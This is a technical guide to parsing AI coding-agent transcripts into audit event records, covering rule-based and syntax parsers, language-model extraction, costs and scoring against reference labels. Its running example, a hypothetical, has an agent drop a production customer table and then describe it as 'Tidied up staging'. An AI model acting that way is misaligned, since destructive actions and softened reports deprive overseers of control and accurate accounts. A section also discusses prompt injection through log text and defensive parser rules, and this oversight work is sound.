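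VCC's full view, which Zhang and Agrawala call lossless, preserves only what is left after the first two stages. VCC removes API errors, progress records, snapshots of file history, reminders that the runtime inserted into the conversation, and some internal tool calls. This suits someone who wants to follow a session, but an auditor might need a snapshot to see what a file contained before the agent overwrote it, or a reminder to see which instruction the agent was following. Event records should therefore point to the raw log, not to VCC's full view.

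In the experiment, one model read the logs of 90 practice tasks and wrote advice, which an agent then used on new tasks. When the model read VCC's views instead of raw JSONL, the agent's success rate was 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points higher across six comparisons. On the smaller test set, of 168 tasks, that range is only two to seven tasks. The drop in token use is more convincing, as the model used 46% to 66% fewer tokens to analyse the logs. So far VCC reads only the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and any other format needs its own lexer and parser.

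Wang and colleagues classify all four systems as rule-based methods that run after the agent has finished. The systems therefore suit auditing better than live monitoring.

### Why commands need a syntax parser

After these steps, the command is usually still a single string of text, which some researchers sort by pattern matching. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) describes a parser that sorts commands into ten kinds of operation, including "unknown", and can mark a file destination as unresolved. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) sorts commands into read, search, edit, test and miscellaneous, based on each command's verb and its observed effect on the files.

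Matching commands by name or keyword is accurate enough to compare how agents spend their steps, where a few errors in a thousand make little difference, but not to find a single deletion. For example, `grep "DROP TABLE" migrations/` contains the dangerous words but only searches for them. `sed -n` prints part of a file, while `sed -i` rewrites the file. `> customers.csv` empties a file without naming any command.

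A syntax parser uses the shell's grammar to turn a command into a syntax tree, showing which words are commands, which are arguments and how the parts connect. Free parsers already exist. *CogTax* (2026), a paper on teaching the command line, uses bashlex, a Python library that handles pipelines, redirections and nested shells. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) uses the Tree-sitter grammar to reduce agents' commands to control structures, verbs and literal values, so that programs can compare them by structure.

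Take the line from the previous section that backs up a table and then drops it:

`pg_dump -t customers shop > customers.sql && psql shop -c "DROP TABLE customers"`

The tree has two commands joined by `&&`, and the first sends its output to a file. The shell treats the SQL as a quoted string, so the parser needs a rule that the text after `psql -c` is SQL. It must then pass that text to an SQL parser, which finds the dropped table. Agents often nest languages like this, and each layer needs its own grammar.

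The joining symbol also affects the status field. Because this line uses `&&`, a success code means that both halves worked, but after a failure code the parser has to check the output to tell which half failed. With `;` instead, the deletion would have run even if the backup had failed, and the shell would have returned only the deletion's code. The log could then show a success even though no backup existed.

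Variables are harder to resolve. In `T=customers; psql shop -c "DROP TABLE $T"`, the parser can substitute the value because it is on the same line. In `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE customers"`, the text doesn't show which database the agent reached. The value of `DATABASE_URL` may be in an earlier entry, in a configuration file or nowhere in the log. If the parser can't find it, the parser should leave the environment unresolved.

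Scripts have the same problem on a larger scale. A syntax parser gets only a program and a file name from `python cleanup.py`. If the agent wrote the script during the run, its contents are in an earlier log entry. The parser should take the last version written before the command ran, then parse the Python and any SQL inside it. If the script already existed, the parser needs the code repository as it was at that time. Sometimes neither the log nor the repository contains the script, for instance when a command downloads it and runs it immediately. The action should then stay unresolved.

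### Where rules work well and where they break

The advantage of rules is speed. On 2017 hardware, Drain parsed the 4.7 million lines of the supercomputer log in about two minutes. In a comparison in *CelerLog* (2026), Drain took 89 seconds on average, while two parsers based on language models took 477 and 1,126 seconds.

Rules also produce the same records every time they run on the same file, so if the number of deletions changes between two runs over an archive, either the log or the rules changed. Drain needs slightly more care because its templates depend on the lines it has already seen and their order. Drain3, which *LogRouter* (2026) describes as the production version, can save its templates, and an auditor should keep that saved state with the records.

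When a rule fails, an engineer can usually find out why. If a record has the wrong environment, they can trace the value to the rule that set it, correct the rule and reparse the archive. They can also add the failed entry to a set of test cases so that the mistake doesn't return.

Adapter failures are most dangerous when they produce no error. If a runtime's new version renames a field, as OpenTelemetry did with the field for the model provider's name, an adapter that looks for the old name may leave the value blank. If the runtime adds a new type of entry, an adapter that skips unfamiliar types will lose every action recorded that way. It is safer to make the adapter reject anything it doesn't recognise. It also helps to check that the number of entries read equals the total converted, rejected and dropped on purpose.

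Truncation can be worse than a new format, because the remaining text may still look complete. Logging software often cuts long commands and outputs to save space. If it cuts `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` after "orders", the remaining text is valid SQL that would delete every row in the table. The parser must therefore check for a truncation marker or a recorded original length before treating any long entry as complete. If a script ran 300 statements and the log kept only the first 100 results, a deletion at statement 250 should be recorded as "attempted", even if all the visible results report success.

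Prose is still the largest gap in what these methods can convert, and it includes people's messages as well as the agent's account of its work. The fields for who requested an action and who approved it usually depend on what people typed. An engineer might approve a cleanup with "yes, go ahead", "fine by me" or "ok, but leave customers alone". A rule that looks for "yes" misses the second and third replies, and a rule that also accepts "ok" would record the third as approval to drop the customer table.

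## Converting logs with language models

A language model can interpret replies that those rules can't handle. For example, it can record "ok, but leave customers alone" as approval for the cleanup, except for the customer table. It can also interpret a script in an unusual language or an error message that nobody wrote a pattern for. But it makes mistakes that fixed rules don't, and much of the work of building a model-based parser is catching them.

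### Extraction step by step

A program first cuts the transcript into overlapping windows, because some runs are too long for a model to read reliably at once. With the overlap, an action near a boundary appears whole in at least one window. Suppose each window has 120 lines and a new one starts every 80 lines. In the run that dropped the customer table, lines 161–280 form one window and lines 241–360 form the next. Both contain the `DROP TABLE` at line 241, but only the first contains line 212, where the agent connected to the live database. If the agent had connected 500 lines earlier, neither window would show the connection. The program should therefore use rules to track the current connection and working directory, and write both at the top of every window.

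The prompt then gives the model the schema and defines every allowed value, with an example that fits and one that doesn't. In the studies that *LLM4Log* reviews, the choice of examples and the handling of variables repeatedly affected accuracy and cost.

Next, the software enforces the schema by letting the model generate only tokens that keep the output valid, so the model can't misspell a field or make up an action type. This prevents most unreadable output, but the values can still be wrong. If the only allowed environments are "staging" and "production", the model has to pick one even when the log shows neither, so every such list needs an "unresolved" option.

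The model must also support each field with a line number and an exact quotation. Part of its output for the dropped table might look like this:

| Field | Value | Line | Quoted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Delete: drop table | 241 | `DROP TABLE customers` |
| Database host | db-live | 212 | `host=db-live dbname=shop` |
| Status | Completed | 242 | `DROP TABLE` |
| Approved by | Unresolved | None | None |

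The database confirms a successful deletion by repeating the words `DROP TABLE`. The company's server list maps "db-live" to "production", so the model doesn't have to infer this from the name.

An ordinary program then checks that each quotation appears on the stated line of the raw log. *CelerLog* uses a similar check on conventional logs. It has the model only list the changing parts of a message, confirms that each part occurs in the original, and leaves the message unchanged if the model's output is invalid.

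This check catches invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the value. A model could record the environment as "staging" and quote line 243, where the agent wrote "Tidied up staging". The program should also check what kind of entry the quotation came from, and reject an environment value quoted from the agent's own message.

Finally, the program merges duplicates. Both windows produced a record of the deletion, and the program can match them by the tool call's identifier. Matching by similar descriptions is riskier, because an agent may drop a table, restore it and drop it again. If the two records disagree, the program keeps the value with the better evidence, here the host from line 212. If the evidence is equally good, the program marks the field as unresolved.

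### FOAP and conversion during a run

Those steps suit archived logs. FOAP, a "federated observability architecture pattern" that Billiris and Gill published in 2026, converts events while the agents are still working. According to Wang and colleagues, FOAP accepts events in any format, uses a language model to help turn each one into a standard record, and keeps the raw event.

This design is attractive because a new event format doesn't require a new adapter. Keeping the raw events is just as important, because a company can convert them again when it finds a mistake. But Wang and colleagues report that in the prototype's evaluation, more varied events could lower the rate of successful normalisation, and latency rose when events were more complex or more of them arrived at once. The lower success rate is a problem because varied events are the main reason to use a model. Even a high success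 rate wouldn't show that the records were accurate if "success" meant only that they fitted the format.

Latency limits what a live monitor can do with such records. The 1,000,000 actions in the invented month come to about 23 a minute. Processing events one at a time, a model that took two seconds for each could handle 30 a minute, so it would keep up on average but fall behind whenever many agents started work at the same time. Parallel calls would clear the queue, but each record would still arrive two seconds late. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. For commands that a monitor must stop before they run, it is better to let rules decide whether to block them and have the model complete the record afterwards.

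### Measured accuracy and cost

Most published measurements come from conventional software logs, where the parser's task is to recover templates. *CelerLog* compares several parsers on 14 public datasets totaling about 50 million lines, using GPT-5.2 wherever a parser needs a language model. Parsing accuracy is the share of messages in which the parser correctly classified every word as fixed or changing.

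| Parser | Method | Average parsing accuracy | Average time per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Rules | 0.481 | 90 seconds |
| LILAC | Language model | 0.639 | 772 seconds |
| LogBatcher | Language model | 0.786 | 477 seconds |
| LUNAR | Language model | 0.830 | 1,126 seconds |
| CelerLog | Statistics and language model | 0.875 | 60 seconds |

CelerLog's time is for eight processor cores. On one core it took 110 seconds, so it isn't faster than Drain on equal hardware. LILAC ran without the labelled examples it normally uses, which probably lowered its score.

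Scores also vary widely between logs. CelerLog scored 1.000 on a remote-login program's logs, which have 38 templates, but 0.451 on a supercomputer's logs, which have 1,241. A company with logs like the supercomputer's would get results far worse than the average.

LUNAR used about 208,000 tokens per dataset and CelerLog about 12,000, which is very few for datasets that average 3.6 million lines. They needed so few because conventional logs repeat themselves, and a parser can query the model about a template once and reuse the answer. *VarParser* (2026) also uses this repetition to call the model less often, which cut parsing time by 51% compared with LILAC. An agent's messages rarely repeat, so a model has to read nearly all of them.

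Choosing a cheaper language model doesn't reliably solve the cost problem. In *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026), the language model with the best results was also the most expensive, and several cheaper ones did worse than small parsers the researchers had trained for the task. A small parser can also run on a company's own machines, which is useful because many companies don't allow operational logs to go to an outside service. *DeepParse* (2026) lists this constraint alongside the cost of reading every line and the variation between runs.

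The scores are weak evidence of how well a parser handles agent transcripts. A parser can identify every changing word in a message without determining whether a deletion happened, where, or who approved it. A company therefore needs to test its parser on its own transcripts before relying on the records.

### Characteristic errors

Several kinds of error are worth testing for separately, because the check that catches one often misses the others.

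A language model may record a planned action as a completed one. Suppose an agent writes "Next I'll drop the old orders table" but reaches its step limit before doing so, and the model records a completed deletion. The sentence it quotes as evidence does appear in the raw log, so the quotation check passes. The parser should accept "completed" only when the record includes a tool call's identifier and evidence of the call's result. Toruk describes a platform that makes this easier by logging plans, tool calls and tool results as separate types of event.

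The model may also record a denied action as one that took place. The log line "Denied: DROP TABLE customers needs approval" can lead it to record a deletion, because the line contains a destructive command and the name of an important table. An agent's statement that it "did not touch the customers table" can cause the same mistake. Toruk's platform has a separate event type for denials, and wherever a runtime provides one, a rule should set the status to "blocked" without using the model.

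Invented arguments are easier to catch, because an exact match against the raw log will expose them. Suppose the log contains `DELETE FROM sessions` and the model records `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true`, because such commands usually have a condition like that. The added condition makes deleting every row in the table look like routine maintenance.

Models also make mistakes with arguments that do appear in the log. When *CelerLog* replaced its statistical step with a language model, parsing accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.622. *CelerLog* attributes the drop to the model marking the wrong words, or too many words, as parameters. These messages were frequent, so simple statistics had plenty of examples to compare and did better than a model that could understand the words.

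The most dangerous error in the running example is a softened description copied from the agent's summary. A model that reads "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables" just after the SQL may record a "cleanup" in "staging", both based on the agent's own words. One remedy is to make two requests. In the first, the model receives only the tool call, its output and the connection, and fills in the action and the target. In the second, it copies the agent's statement into a separate field.

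Checking the quotations in a model's output against the log doesn't reveal actions the model left out. For example, if a window contains 40 actions, the model might return 39 correctly quoted records and omit the action that gave a contractor administrator rights. A program can prevent most of these omissions by listing the window's tool-call identifiers beforehand and rejecting any output that leaves one out. This doesn't help when a single call runs a script of 300 statements and the model summarises them all as "maintenance", so for scripts the program has to count the statements too.

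A language model can produce different records from the same log lines on a rerun. For example, it might label an action "delete: drop table" on one run and "update: change schema" on the next, which changes the month's count of deletions although the log hasn't changed. *DeepParse* says this variation breaks auditability. Setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. The boundaries between events can also move. Wang and colleagues point out that links back to the source text don't guarantee that a second pass will divide a transcript in the same way.

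It is practical to save the model's output, with the model version and the prompt, and reuse the saved copy from then on. Rerunning the model on a sample of the logs shows which fields change between runs. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that a value is right, because a model that misreads "Tidied up staging" once may well misread it the same way every time.

### Extracting and inferring

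The log often doesn't show why an agent did something. A model asked to fill in a "reason" field will usually write something anyway. Its answer may be reasonable, but it is an inference rather than a quotation from the log.

Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, try to reconstruct the reasoning of agents whose models answer without writing out any steps. They give a second agent, with the same model and settings, the original input and output, and have it generate reasoning that could connect the two. In their tests on coding agents' failures, they collected at least ten such accounts per task.

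Watson then checks each account. It masks one part of the original input at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the agent's output change, which shows how strongly each part influenced the output. A judge model discards accounts that underemphasise the influential parts or overemphasise the others. Another model summarises what the remaining accounts have in common.

The reconstruction can help with debugging. In one case, a coding agent failed to find a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, and the reconstruction focused on a test file. A developer added a hint that the fix was not in the tests, and the agent then found the right file. The gains on multiple-choice questions were less consistent. In six comparisons by Rombaut and colleagues, feedback that used the reconstruction changed first-attempt accuracy by between −2.4 and +2.9 percentage points relative to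 feedback based on the answer alone.

A reconstruction can be helpful, but it is not a record of what happened inside the agent. Watson checks that an account fits the input and the output, but several incompatible accounts could fit equally well. Rombaut and colleagues themselves call the recovered reasoning "plausible".

For the dropped customer table, a similar method might suggest that the agent believed it was still connected to staging. That idea would be useful for an investigator to test, but it isn't enough to justify writing "accidental deletion" in an event record. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent runs, is stricter. It records what the agent and its tools observably did and doesn't claim to reconstruct the model's reasoning.

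Some agents write out their reasoning. A parser can quote this text as the agent's statement, but it isn't necessarily a reliable explanation. Rombaut and colleagues cite experiments in which hints changed models' answers, but the models didn't mention the hints when explaining their answers.

Much smaller inferences cause the same problem. If an agent drops four tables and the log shows that the first three were in staging but omits the connection for the fourth, a model may fill in "staging" because it fits the pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend that future formats separate observed content from content that a tool has normalised, summarised, annotated or inferred. At a minimum, each field needs a label showing whether its value was quoted from the log, derived by a rule or inferred. An auditor searching for production deletions can then include records where "staging" was only inferred.

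### Treating log text as data

Log text is untrusted because it can include web pages, files and messages from outsiders, and this content can steer the model that reads it. The prompt should mark the log as material to describe and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. The model may still follow them, so the surrounding system should limit the damage. The parser needs no tools, no network access and no permission to change existing records. If it runs without these and its output format is fixed, the worst likely result is a wrong record.

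A wrong record can still hide a deletion, so the most important fields should come from machine-written sources. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes the action type from the tool's metadata, such as the operation name and resource type, rather than from the content of the call. This works well for a tool called `delete_table`, but the metadata for a general shell or SQL tool shows only that the agent ran something. A syntax parser then has to read the command, as the previous section described, and its result should override the language model's.

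He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, go further in a design for server logs that AI agents read. They store operational facts in typed fields and keep free text elsewhere, with only a reference in the record. None of the 50 attempts to inject instructions succeeded against any version of their system. That is encouraging, but with only 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be up to about 6%. The design is hard to apply in full to agent transcripts, because the parser has to read the requests and approvals in the free text. The fields that record them will have to remain less trustworthy than the others.

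### A hybrid pipeline and its cost

The best arrangement is to let rules convert everything they can and send only the remainder to a model. For the invented month, the pipeline would work like this:

1. Rules list every tool call and fill in the time, the run, the agent, the connection and the result.
2. Syntax parsers read the shell commands and the SQL.
3. A model gets what is left, such as unfamiliar formats, scripts in unsupported languages and people's approvals.
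4. A program checks the model's quotations and identifiers, and marks any field that fails as unresolved.

*CelerLog* provides the best evidence for this division of labour, though again from conventional logs. It sent 98.7% of messages to its statistical step and 1.3% to the model. When the researchers instead split messages between the two at random, grouping accuracy fell from 0.927 to 0.696 and token use more than quadrupled.

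Removing the language model lowered parsing accuracy only from 0.875 to 0.815. But a score that counts each template once, regardless of how many messages it covers, fell from 0.773 to 0.473. The model had mostly helped with rare templates, where an auditor most needs help.

When a log format will recur, the model can write a reusable parsing rule rather than convert each entry itself. *DeepParse* has a model write regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns, for an ordinary parser to apply. *Semantic Observability for Autonomous Systems Diagnostics* (Solanki, Todkar and Min, 2026) proposes a similar design at Siemens. The system computes a signature from each log entry's structure and looks for a saved pattern. If there is none, a model writes one, and the system tests it on a synthetic batch before saving it. Once a pattern is saved, the target is under 0.02 milliseconds per entry,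 but the paper leaves measurements for later work.

If a saved pattern is wrong, the pipeline will convert every entry in that format incorrectly. Synthetic test entries may not include the unusual cases where the pattern fails. An engineer should test each new pattern on real entries, including entries for failed and blocked actions, before the pipeline uses it.

*REGAL* (Agrawal, 2026), which describes an architecture for giving AI agents access to company data, argues that models should read processed records but never affect how the system computes them. A hybrid parser can't fully follow this principle because a model writes some of its records directly. It can come close by keeping those records in a separate layer and saving each one with its source lines. Anyone who rebuilds the archive can then reuse the saved records without calling the model again.

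The cost depends mainly on the number of input and output tokens. This example assumes a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each action takes up three lines of the log, totaling 600 tokens. The instructions add 3,000 input tokens to each request, and each finished record takes 300 output tokens.

If the model reads everything in the overlapping windows described earlier, it needs 37,500 requests and writes 1.5 million records, a third of them duplicates. In the hybrid, suppose rules convert 950,000 actions and the model converts the other 50,000. Each of those 50,000 needs its own request, with 2,000 tokens of surrounding log.

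| | Model reads everything | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the model | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Input tokens | 1,012.5 million | 250 million |
| Output tokens | 450 million | 15 million |
| Input cost | $2,025 | $500 |
| Output cost | $4,500 | $150 |
| Total for the month | $6,525 | $650 |

The hybrid costs a tenth as much as having the model read everything, even though it sends more context with each action. Most of the cost of reading everything comes from writing the records, so shortening the quotations would save more than shortening the prompt. If long tool outputs brought each action to 5,000 tokens, reading everything would cost over $15,000 in input alone. The hybrid could keep its 2,000-token limit, but it might cut off something important.

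The model will not resolve all 50,000 actions. If it classifies 30,000, the other 20,000 stay unresolved, as assumed earlier for the invented month.

The hybrid has a serious weakness of its own, because an action misread by a rule never reaches the model. Some of the savings should therefore go towards having the model check actions that the rules converted. At 1.3 cents per action, checking a random 10,000 would cost $130, and a person could examine the cases where the rule and the model disagree. A random sample of that size would contain few high-stakes actions, if any, so the model should also check every action from a run that had write access to production.

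## Scoring a parser against reference labels

Comparing the rules' records with the model's shows where the two disagree, but not which is right or how often both are wrong. To find out, a company needs reference labels, event records checked by people or an independent source. It then runs the parser on the same logs and compares its output with the labels.

Researchers have scored conventional log parsers against reference labels for years. Their measures apply to templates rather than event records, but are a good starting point because the measures' weaknesses are well documented.

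### Three measures for log parsers

Suppose a log has ten messages. Eight are heartbeats, which a program sends to show it is still running. The other two record a table deletion and a file deletion. The correct templates are `Heartbeat from worker *`, `Deleted table *` and `Deleted file *`. The parser gets the heartbeats right but merges the two deletions into `Deleted * *`.

- Grouping accuracy is the share of messages that the parser put in exactly the right group, together with every message that has the same true template and no others. The eight heartbeats qualify and the deletions don't, so the score is 0.8.
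- Parsing accuracy is the share of messages for which the parser's template is right word for word. This is also 0.8.
- Template accuracy counts templates instead of messages. Precision is the share of the parser's templates that are correct, here one of two. Recall is the share of the true templates that the parser recovered, here one of three. F1 combines them as `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`, which gives 0.4.

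If the log had 9,998 heartbeats instead of eight, grouping and parsing accuracy would both rise to 0.9998, although the parser still wouldn't distinguish a deleted table from a deleted file. Template F1 would stay at 0.4. *Guidelines for Assessing the Accuracy of Log Message Template Identification Techniques* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2022) proposed template accuracy for this reason, also using heartbeats as an example.

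Grouping accuracy can also favour the wrong parser. Suppose parser B keeps the deletions apart but gives one of the original eight heartbeats its own template, `Heartbeat from worker 3`. The main heartbeat group is now incomplete, so all eight heartbeats count as wrong.

| | Parser A merges the deletions | Parser B splits off one heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping accuracy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Parsing accuracy | 0.8 | 0.9 |
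| Template F1 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

An auditor would much prefer parser B, but it has by far the lower grouping accuracy.

The measures differ just as much on real logs. On the 16 logs that Khan and colleagues used, Drain averaged 0.87 for grouping accuracy but 0.29 for parsing accuracy, with template precision of 0.27 and recall of 0.29. Many of its templates were wrong but still grouped the messages correctly. *UniParser* (2022) gives an example in which every message contained the path "/etc/data/" and the word "success". Existing parsers treated both as fixed text, although they were values that could change, and still scored 100% for grouping. In an agent's log, the same mistake might lose the name of a deleted table.

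Khan and colleagues recommend template accuracy when the values in messages matter and a message's importance doesn't depend on how often it appears, both of which are true of an audit. They also sort wrong templates into too general, too specific or a mixture. About 19% of Drain's templates were too general and 33% too specific. Overly general templates are worse for an auditor, who can easily combine two templates that mean the same thing but may never notice that `Deleted * *` covers two different actions.

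### Errors in the benchmark labels

Most published scores come from Loghub, a collection of logs from real systems. Its creators labelled 2,000 messages from each of 16 systems by hand, often without access to the source code. Khan and colleagues' correction rules changed an average of 28.5% of each system's templates. One template for Hadoop, a data-processing system, was `nodeBlacklistingEnabled:true`, which treated "true" as fixed text, but the source code showed that it was a variable.

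The corrections changed which parser had the highest parsing accuracy. Before them, an older parser called SLCT led with 0.30, and Drain had 0.29. Afterwards, Drain had 0.34 and SLCT had 0.27. The corrections may also contain errors, because the researchers could check them against the source code for only three of the 16 systems.

The corrections mostly changed the wording of templates rather than merging them. *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models for Log Parsing* (2024) reports that the number of distinct templates fell only from 1,363 to 1,354. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the corrected files also had a new fault, extra spaces in the message text, which caused scoring errors until the researchers restored the original text.

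Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques*, built a larger replacement, Loghub-2.0, which covers 14 systems. On average, each system has 3.6 million labelled messages instead of 2,000, and 249 templates instead of 82. There were too many messages to label one at a time, so a program first grouped and sorted similar ones. Five annotators independently wrote templates for each group. The program then matched every message to a template and sent any that didn't fit back to the annotators.

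Scores fell on the new data. Jiang and colleagues added a measure that applies the grouping test to templates instead of messages. In the ten-message example, it would also be 0.4. Drain's score on this measure dropped from 0.75 to about 0.55. Parsers also identified the fixed and changing words less accurately in rare templates than in common ones.

Messages with many changing parts were harder still. Drain averaged over 0.95 on every measure for messages with no changing parts. For messages with five or more changing parts, the best of the five parsers compared scored 0.16 on the new grouping measure, and none of the others exceeded 0.03. Parsers may therefore score poorly on agent logs, where one tool call can easily have more than five arguments.

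Loghub-2.0 has label errors too. *Preprocessing is All You Need* (2024) points to a Hadoop template with a missing bracket, which makes the "correct" value "32>" instead of "32". Researchers also disagree about what a correct template is, which is a bigger problem. In *A Story About Cohesion and Separation*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored six parsers against five versions of the Loghub-2.0 labels, four of which applied different correction rules from earlier research. On logs from OpenStack, a cloud platform, one parser's parsing accuracy varied by 0.517 across versions. On 8 of the 14 datasets, the parser with the best parsing accuracy changed with the version.

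Grouping scores didn't change between versions, so the versions agreed on which messages belong together and disagreed on which words in a message can vary. A small lead in parsing accuracy may therefore reflect the label rules more than the parser. The old data also stays in use because researchers need to compare their results with older work. *DeepParse* (2026), for example, still tests on the 2,000-message sets, with corrected labels, because the parsers it is compared with were tested on them.

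### Why template scores are not enough for agent logs

A parser that turns `DROP TABLE customers` into the template `DROP TABLE *` and the value "customers" would get a perfect score on all three measures. Its event record could still contain the wrong environment, an approval nobody gave, or a status of "completed" for a command that a control blocked.

Template scores can also penalise a parser for correctly giving the same action type to entries with different templates, such as a table deletion through SQL and one through an admin console. The agent's own sentences have no true template to compare against.

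A scoring scheme for event records must also define in advance where one event ends and the next begins, since two passes over a transcript may divide it differently. It will probably need its own reference labels too. Wang and colleagues found that public datasets of agent runs differ in format and level of annotation detail, and that many label where a run failed instead of what each action was.

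*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) found no strong correlation between parsers' scores and how well anomaly detectors worked on the parsers' output, even for conventional logs. The next section explains why.

### Scoring event records

Researchers who extract events from news or medical text have a more suitable method. Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, show that many scores in that field work the same way. A program pairs the system's records with the reference records, adds up how similar the pairs are, and divides by the total for one side or the other to get precision or recall. For agent logs, this becomes four steps:

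1. Pair each of the parser's records with the reference event that has the same tool-call identifier and, for scripts, the same statement number.
2. Compare the action types. If the parser recorded a table deletion as an update, that is a missed deletion and a false update.
3. Compare the other fields in every pair whose types agree.
4. Score the high-stakes actions again, separately.

When identifiers are missing, a program can choose the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. Chen and colleagues note that the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, does this efficiently.

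Each parser record should be paired with at most one reference record, and each reference record with at most one parser record. Otherwise, a parser that wrote separate records for the command, the tool's output and the agent's message could pair all three with one real deletion and get a perfect score. With one-to-one pairing, two of the three count as false records and precision falls.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found that several details make published scores hard to compare, including duplicates and predictions with no position in the text, which could match any of several mentions. The line numbers in each event record prevent that ambiguity. Data preparation matters even more. In their tests, switching to another common script for preparing the same dataset lowered one model's F1 by 15 percentage points, and 63% of the 116 papers they surveyed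 didn't specify a script. A company comparing two parsers should therefore split the logs into entries the same way for both.

Here are invented results for a test set of 1,000 actions. The 40 high-stakes actions are the 20 dropped tables, which all held customer data, and the 20 changes to access rights. The company took these 40 from past incidents and staged runs, and chose the other 960 at random.

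| Action type | Reference events | Parser's records | Correct pairs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 600 | 605 | 594 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Create or update | 250 | 252 | 240 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Delete a row or file | 110 | 108 | 103 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Drop a table | 20 | 16 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Change access rights | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All types | 1,000 | 997 | 968 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

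The parser missed a quarter of the dropped tables, despite an overall recall of 0.97. This is another form of the heartbeat problem, since reads and updates make up most of the total.

The precision figures won't apply to the full log, where high-stakes actions are far rarer than in this test set. If the parser wrongly reports one dropped table among 980 other actions, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false reports in the invented month, compared with at most 50 real drops. A single error is very weak evidence of the true rate, though. The recall figures apply better, if the staged deletions resemble real ones.

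Accuracy for a field is the share of correct pairs in which its value is right. Say the parser found 15 of 20 dropped tables and got the environment right for 13 of them. Its accuracy for the environment field is 87%, but it got both the type and the environment right for only 65% of the 20. Peng and colleagues criticise studies that report only the higher kind of figure, because in real use a system has to find an event before it can fill in the fields. It also helps to calculate field accuracy separately for each value, because if 95% of actions are in staging, a parser that always writes "staging" will be 95% accurate.

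Fields need different comparison rules. Action types and environments should match exactly, but "customers" and "public.customers" may be the same table, and two clocks may differ by a second. The field scores can then be averaged into one score for the record, so a ten-field record that is wrong only in the environment scores 0.9. Chen and colleagues also describe multiplying the scores, which gives the same record 0. Multiplication suits the fields that a detector relies on, such as the environment.

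I would count a high-stakes action as found only if the parser recorded the right type, target and environment. I would also separate the failures that the parser flagged from those it did not.

| Result for the 40 high-stakes actions | Actions |
|---|---|
| Right type, target and environment | 28 |
| Type or environment marked unresolved | 7 |
| Wrong or missing, with nothing to flag the problem | 5 |

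Strict recall is 70%. A reviewer can still find the seven unresolved actions but not the five silent errors, so the share of silent errors (12.5% here) is probably the best single figure for comparing parsers. Forty actions are too few to measure it precisely. The section on estimating missed actions covers this problem.

Drug-safety research has a precedent for a separate score. *PHEE* (2022), which presents a dataset for extracting drug-related events from medical text, uses one score for finding the right type of event and others for marking the right words. *PHEE* argues that detecting a side effect matters more than identifying the exact word that signals it.

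### Making the reference labels

Annotators need a written guide before they start. It should define what counts as one action and settle hard cases, such as blocked commands, retries and scripts with several statements. It should also restrict annotators to evidence in the log. If the log doesn't show which database the agent reached, the correct label for the environment is "unresolved", even if an annotator knows the answer. The true value can go in a separate column. Any difference between the parser's output and the label is a parser error. Comparing the label with the true value shows what the log leaves out.

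Two annotators then label the same entries independently, without seeing the parser's output, because it could influence their labels. A trial round of about 50 entries will expose most of the gaps in the guide.

The next step is to measure how well the annotators agree. For Loghub-2.0, Jiang and colleagues calculated the share of templates that all five annotators wrote identically, which averaged 0.926. Simple agreement works for templates because people rarely write the same one by chance, but it is misleading for a rare label such as "high-stakes", where two annotators who almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time.

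Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 entries as high-stakes, but only 10 of those entries are the same. They agree on those 10 and on 970 ordinary entries, so observed agreement is 0.98. By chance, they would both mark an entry as high-stakes with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both mark it as ordinary with probability 0.98 × 0.98, which adds up to 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, which is well below the observed agreement because only half of the entries each annotator marked as high-stakes were also marked by the other.

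A low kappa often means that the labeling guide is unclear. Calculating kappa separately for each field shows which fields it is unclear about. People will probably agree more often about the tool's name than about whether "fine by me" approved a deletion.

A third person then decides each disagreement and adds the reason to the guide. The Loghub-2.0 annotators instead settled their disagreements by discussion. These often arose because an annotator had treated words such as "root" or "True" as fixed text. Keeping the original labels also helps, because a parser's mistake is less worrying on an entry that two careful annotators disagreed on than on one they found obvious.

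Annotators can also agree and both be wrong. If the transcript contains only "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables", two people may well label the deletion as a staging cleanup, even if the tables were in another environment. Wherever possible, labels for the action, target and environment should come from the target system, for example from the database's audit log or the cloud provider's record of calls. Khan and colleagues followed a similar principle in their 2023 study, taking reference templates from the logging statements in the source code because hand-made labels were prone to error.

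Reference labels can also come from a monitor outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSight, which uses small probes in the operating system to record the model's traffic and the agent's effects on the system. According to the survey, records from outside usually have less information about the agent, so someone has to match them to the right run. They also can't show who requested or approved an action, so annotators still have to label those fields.

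Staged runs are the easiest source of labels for rare actions. An engineer can have an agent drop tables and change access rights in a disposable copy of the system, so the correct records are known in advance. The runs should include scripts, failed commands and misleading summaries, or they will be easier to parse than real incidents.

### When to score the parser again

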